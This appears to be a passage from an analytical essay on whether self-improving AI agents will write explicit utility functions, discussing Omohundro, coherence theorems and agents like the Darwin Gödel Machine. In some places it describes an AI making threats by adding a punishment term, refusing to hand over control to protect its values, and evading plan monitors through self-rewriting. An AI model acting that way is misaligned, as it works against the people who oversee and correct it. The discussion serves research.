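*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published version of a March 2008 talk, makes the clearest case for writing the goal down. It argues that designers may leave a goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, but a system that can foresee its own later rewrites will realize that they can serve its present goal only if that goal is clear. Otherwise, an agent that loves books might acquire the goal of burning them through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. A system that plays both chess and checkers also needs a way to weigh one against the other, which a utility function provides.

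The standard example of a weakness is a circular preference. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $50 for each move to a city it prefers. Starting in Memphis, it will pay a total of $150 to move to Chicago, then New York, then back to Memphis.

Evolution removes such weaknesses only when something exploits them. Omohundro describes a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. Its ancestors had never seen a bumper. A self-improving system could find such a fault by examining its own design, before anything in its surroundings exposed it.

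### Whether a trained agent meets the premises

Coding agents pursue tasks persistently, so it is reasonable to say that they have goals in some sense. But the task comes from the prompt, and the same weights will pursue a different task when given a different prompt. Earlier writers often had another kind of system in mind. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* specifies a future AI whose goals are "realized by a utility function", and sets aside the reinforcement learners of its day. Such a system has a utility function by definition, so there is no question of whether it would acquire one.

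It is also hard to tell from the experiments whether agents want to improve themselves, because a prompt or an outer program told each one to rewrite itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) disputes that AI systems would want to. An agent that cannot tell whether a successor would share its goals has some reason not to rewrite itself, and Omohundro himself says that a small change in an agent's goals could ruin its entire future.

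Omohundro expected a self-improving system to avoid this danger by understanding itself. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he defined such systems as having formal models of their own program, programming language, logic and hardware, and added that none existed yet. Present coding agents meet only part of this definition, because they can read their scaffolds but have no formal model of the weights that determine their actions.

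The agent also doesn't have to state its goal to preserve it. If its dispositions are in the weights, it can keep the weights and rewrite only the scaffold, as most of these systems did. A new scaffold can still change how the agent behaves, but testing for such changes is easier than translating billions of weights into a formula. Omohundro's reason for writing the goal down is much stronger when the agent has to replace the weights.

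Removing every weakness would also take too much computation. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans for the next twenty steps, before counting the ways the world might respond. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the assumption of unlimited computing a serious drawback of this model of agents. Omohundro included the condition that removing irrationalities is not "too expensive in terms of resources", and later made the weaker claim in the title of *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013).

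*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) shows how this limit applies to a language model's beliefs. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 70% and no rain a probability of 50%. It would pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the model loses $0.20 on the pair, or $0.10 if the bookmaker may sell it only half of each. To make the two probabilities consistent, each would have to fall by the same 0.10, to 60% and 40%. The paper uses this measure of inconsistency as a training objective. A computer can check small groups of statements efficiently, but checking all of a model's beliefs together is far harder. The paper therefore predicts that training against simple patterns of bets will not protect a model against more complex ones.

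### What the exploitation argument proves

Omohundro's claim that an agent wastes resources unless it maximizes expected utility has received the most criticism. He based it on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. By the theorem, an agent's choices maximize the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
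|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
| Independence | Mixing X and Y with the same chance of Z does not reverse a preference between them |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse |

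In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that this theorem does not mention losing resources. Linking the theorem to such losses requires showing that an agent that violates any of the axioms can be exploited. According to Thornley, Omohundro's 2007 paper overlooked the completeness and continuity axioms.

An agent violates completeness if its preferences have a gap. Suppose a coding agent compares a fast program with a more readable one and prefers neither. If it were indifferent between them, a slight speedup would make it prefer the fast program. If it still has no preference after the speedup, its preferences have a gap, and assigning each program a single number can't represent them.

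Someone could try to exploit this gap in the agent's preferences. The agent might swap A for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B, and then swap B for A⁻, a slightly slower version of A, since it doesn't prefer B to A⁻ either. It would end up with a program it considers worse than the one it started with.

But the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option the agent considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has swapped A for B refuses to swap B for A⁻. The policy blocks every trap of this type. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices, the policy also never requires it to act against a preference. A self-rewriting agent could adopt the policy without a utility function, by adding a lasting record of the options it has turned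 down.

A commenter offered a short theorem as a counterexample to the title of Thornley's essay. If an agent puts a price on every switch between situations, and nobody can profit by leading it through a series of switches back to where it started, its preferences contain no cycles like the Memphis one. The commenter also argued that a summary in English cannot list every assumption of a theorem. Thornley answered that ruling out cycles is much weaker than establishing all four axioms. By the end they agreed about the mathematics, including that the short theorem assumes completeness, and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made an error. Thornley seems right on the point that matters here, since avoiding exploitation does not by itself make an agent an expected-utility maximizer.

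An agent could satisfy all four axioms without containing a utility function. The lecture slides *Utilities* give the example of a table that lists the best move for every position in tic-tac-toe. A program that looks up its moves in this table plays perfectly, and so behaves exactly like a maximizer, but it stores no values and computes no expectations. Omohundro's theorem, if repaired, would support a prediction about the system's behavior, but the prediction that the system will write down its utility function depends on the separate argument about preserving goals.

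### Pressure towards coherence

Critics also dispute that coherence implies having a goal. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behavior fits some utility function after the fact, so fitting one does not make a system goal-directed. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this as technically sound, but objects that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness.

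Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defends a weaker version of the original claim, in which the arguments show a pressure toward goal-directed behavior but not its necessity. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly argues that a system with some minimal goal-directedness will be under some pressure to become more coherent, though the arguments do not prove that it must. Richard Ngo objected in a reply to Grace that a stronger argument for such pressure would leave the main problem unsolved, because this notion of maximizing still applies to every agent.

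We can tell whether an agent has written a utility function into its code by reading the code, so Ngo's objection only affects what we can infer from behavior. An agent that stops making circular trades has become more coherent, but it could have done so through a better prompt, a memory, further training or a written utility function. The pressure that Grace describes favors the written function over the others only if that function takes fewer resources or is more reliable.

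### Why a trained agent might still build a maximizer

An explicit utility function could be more reliable for an agent that runs as many copies. Suppose one copy pays $5 for extra computing to save an hour, while another accepts an hour's delay to save $2. Together they have spent $3 and saved no time. Each copy might have a good defense of its choice, and neither would notice the waste. If both followed a written rule that valued an hour at $4, they would both refuse these trades. Omohundro mentions this kind of conflict, in which sensible choices by the parts of a system produce a poor result overall.

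A second reason is that others can exploit an agent's inconsistency. If small changes in wording change what an agent will accept, anyone who can talk to it many times can search for the wording that gets them the best price. Code that evaluates a function the same way each time removes some of this variation. *Math for AI safety* adds that competition may, over time, select for agents that are well described as maximizing an objective, even if nobody designed them that way.

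The strongest reason for an agent to write down an explicit utility function arises when its underlying model is about to be replaced. The agent can't preserve its dispositions by copying a file, because the new model will have different weights. But it could leave a written function that its successor could check plans against, and that later successors could compare with the original to detect changes. Both checks would be much harder with only a vague sense of the old model's preferences.

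Other agents could also read such a function. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that a utility function others can at least partly observe would help an AI make credible promises and threats. This gives the AI a reason to change its function, since adding a term for punishing anyone who harms it, and showing others the result, may deter them. Omohundro credits this point to Carl Shulman and lists it as an exception to the rule that an agent will preserve its utility function.

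### Why it might not

To write an explicit utility function, the agent would have to know what to put in it. A commenter on the essay *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, by philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, asks how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture. When people plan, they can use what their brains encode as well as what they can write down. A language model's dispositions are likewise spread across its weights, and its description of them may be wrong.

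Mistakes in a written description of an agent's preferences matter more once something maximizes it. Suppose an agent's actual choices favor programs that are correct, fast and readable, but its written function includes only correctness and speed. The language model would have kept choosing readable code without being told to, but a planner that follows the function would sacrifice any amount of readability for a small gain in speed. SICA's formula had this type of fault, because it gave a respectable score to an agent that quit immediately. An agent that foresaw such results, like the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, would refuse to hand over control in order to protect its current values.

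Written planners are also a poor fit for open-ended work. The planner in the bug-fixing example compared two actions with three possible outcomes. A real repair might break another feature, slow the program down, confuse the next programmer or solve a different problem from the one the user meant. Someone has to list these outcomes and estimate their probabilities before the planner can compare actions, and language models are useful largely because they can respond sensibly without such a list. When rewriting did replace a learned component with ordinary code, the task was narrow.

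This is true of present methods but could change. A written planner might do better if language models became able to write accurate simulations of the situations they work in, though training the core might still take fewer resources. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) trains models to keep to the beliefs they have expressed and choose the action with the highest expected utility, then tests them on new subjects, wordings and payoffs. In some problems, irrelevant text replaces a utility that the decision requires, and the models learn to recognize when they lack the information to justify a choice. This training aims at the consistency that Omohundro predicted, but stores it in the weights, and people decide to do the training.

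Finally, the acceptance tests don't directly reward consistent choices. The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark consists of separate tasks, and nobody exploits an agent's inconsistency by offering it a series of bad trades between them. A rewrite that made the agent's choices more consistent would help it become a parent only if the rewrite also helped it solve more tasks. In this respect the machine resembles evolution as Omohundro describes it, which doesn't correct a weakness until something in the environment exploits it. The agents could have looked further ahead than evolution does, but their instructions directed them to failed programming tasks.

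Human behavior also offers some evidence. Omohundro cited the billions of dollars that people spend on self-improvement as a sign that intelligent systems seek it. A comment on *AI prediction case study 5*, which examines his prediction, cites the many people who don't seek it as evidence against this. People have known the formula for expected utility for generations and use it to price insurance or compare investments, but hardly anyone has written down a utility function for their whole life and obeyed it. The comparison is loose because people cannot rewrite their own brains, but it suggests that a capable learned agent can find explicit maximization useful for particular problems without adopting it in general.

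The difficulty of stating one's values seems the most important of these arguments, because it doesn't shrink as the planner improves. An agent that had to replace its core would still have a good reason to leave its successor some record of its goals, but it is much less certain that this record would be a utility function.

### Explicit search with a learned scorer

An agent can also use code to make the final choice while its core model evaluates the options. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent partly works this way. Its code compares patches by their test results, and the model breaks ties.

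How close such an agent comes to being an explicit utility maximizer depends on which parts of the calculation are written.

| Design | Values of outcomes | Probabilities | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully written planner | Code | Code | Code |
| Written values, learned forecasts | Code | Core | Code |
| Learned scorer | Core | Core | Code |
| Model chooses directly | Core | Core | Core |

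The first two designs are explicit utility maximizers, because anyone can read their utility functions. The learned scorer is not, although it contains a line of code that picks the option with the highest score. Changing that line would change how the agent searches, but the weights determine how it ranks the options.

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is close to the second design. The rules of Go define winning, a neural network estimates the chance of winning from a given position, and search code uses the estimates to choose a move. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the chance of winning is the expected utility. DeepMind could build AlphaGo this way because Go has a short and complete definition of success, which most programming work lacks.

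Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that language agents could move toward explicit utility maximization. Some agents already have the language model rate the importance of each of their memories, and the same method could assign probabilities to statements and utilities to outcomes. If the model supplied both, the agent would use the expected utility formula, but its values would still come from the model. If people or the agent fixed the utilities in code, the agent would become an explicit utility maximizer that still relied on the model for probabilities.

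Even with written utilities, such an agent would still depend on its core model. In the bug-fixing example, rewriting the module had an expected utility of 7, and the small patch had 6. If the model put the chance of breaking the software at 15% instead of 10%, the rewrite would be worth only 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−20) = 5.5, and the agent would choose the patch. A different model could therefore reverse the decision even if the utility function stayed the same.

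Scoring patches makes an agent's choices modestly more coherent. A model that compares patches in pairs might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it instead gives each patch one number and the code picks the highest, that cycle cannot occur within the set. The model may still score the next set inconsistently, and a wide search will tend to find patches that it overrates. Even so, ordinary scaffold edits could plausibly make an agent more like a maximizer in this way, one kind of decision at a time, without anyone having written down its overall goal.

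### Goals written in English

A goal written as a sentence can also satisfy Omohundro's reasons for making goals explicit. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe language agents that store their goals, beliefs and plans as English text in files. The scaffold passes the relevant sentences to a language model, which turns them into a plan. In Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, an agent named Sam Moore began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading the other agents to vote for him.

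Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are easier to align with what people want. Researchers once tried to train a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the brick upside down. A language agent would be told to put the red brick on the blue one, and its model would not treat flipping the brick as following that instruction. People can also read the agent's plans before it acts. A second model could grade each plan for how well it serves the goal and how dangerous it is, and the scaffold could block any plan that failed.

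An agent can store a sentence of this kind, protect it, pass it to its successor and check whether anyone has changed it, which is much of what Omohundro wanted from a utility function. The step from "the system will make its goal clear" to "the system will write a utility function" is therefore weaker than it was in 2007, when no program could act sensibly on an ordinary sentence.

Unlike a complete utility function, the sentence has a meaning that depends on the model interpreting it. An agent told to "keep the software reliable" might refuse a risky update under one model and install it under the next, although the text is unchanged and comparing the two files would reveal no difference. The sentence also doesn't specify how much reliability is worth giving up for speed. An agent could add numbers for such cases as they arise, but its goal would then be only partly numerical and would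 still rely on the model for everything the numbers omit.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether a very advanced model might secretly promote goals of its own in the plans it writes. They think this unlikely, partly because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, and it has no information about the agent's architecture. This reasoning does not apply to self-rewriting agents such as SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the model's task was to read and change the agent's code. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also rely on the weights staying fixed while the agent runs, so that any long-term plan would have to appear in the agent's readable memory. Systems such as SEAL remove this safeguard too, because they update the model's weights.

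### How much the experiments could show

No agent in the table rewrote itself into a utility maximizer, but this is weak evidence against Omohundro's prediction because the experiments gave agents little reason to do so. Most of the experiments kept the same language model throughout, so their agents never had to explain their goals to a successor with different dispositions. SEAL changed the model's weights, but its researchers chose the questions, and the model had no goal of its own to preserve.

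People also set the objective in nearly every case. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine would have gained nothing by writing down its values unless doing so helped it fix bugs in software such as Django. Gödel Agent could edit everything, but it ran for at most 30 rounds on questions with known answers. In these experiments, agents selected by benchmark scores tended to write better tools, memories and search procedures.

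A fairer test would give an agent several conflicting goals, months of work, and other agents that try to exploit its inconsistencies. Researchers would tell it in advance when a different model will replace its core. It could leave its successor anything it liked, including examples, instructions in English, test cases or a numerical function, and decide how much control each would have. Running some agents without the exploiters, and others without the change of model, would show which pressure matters. If agents facing both pressures regularly wrote utility functions and gave them control over the successor's decisions, that would support Omohundro's prediction. If they left long notes and worked examples instead, that would count against it, at least for agents of that ability.
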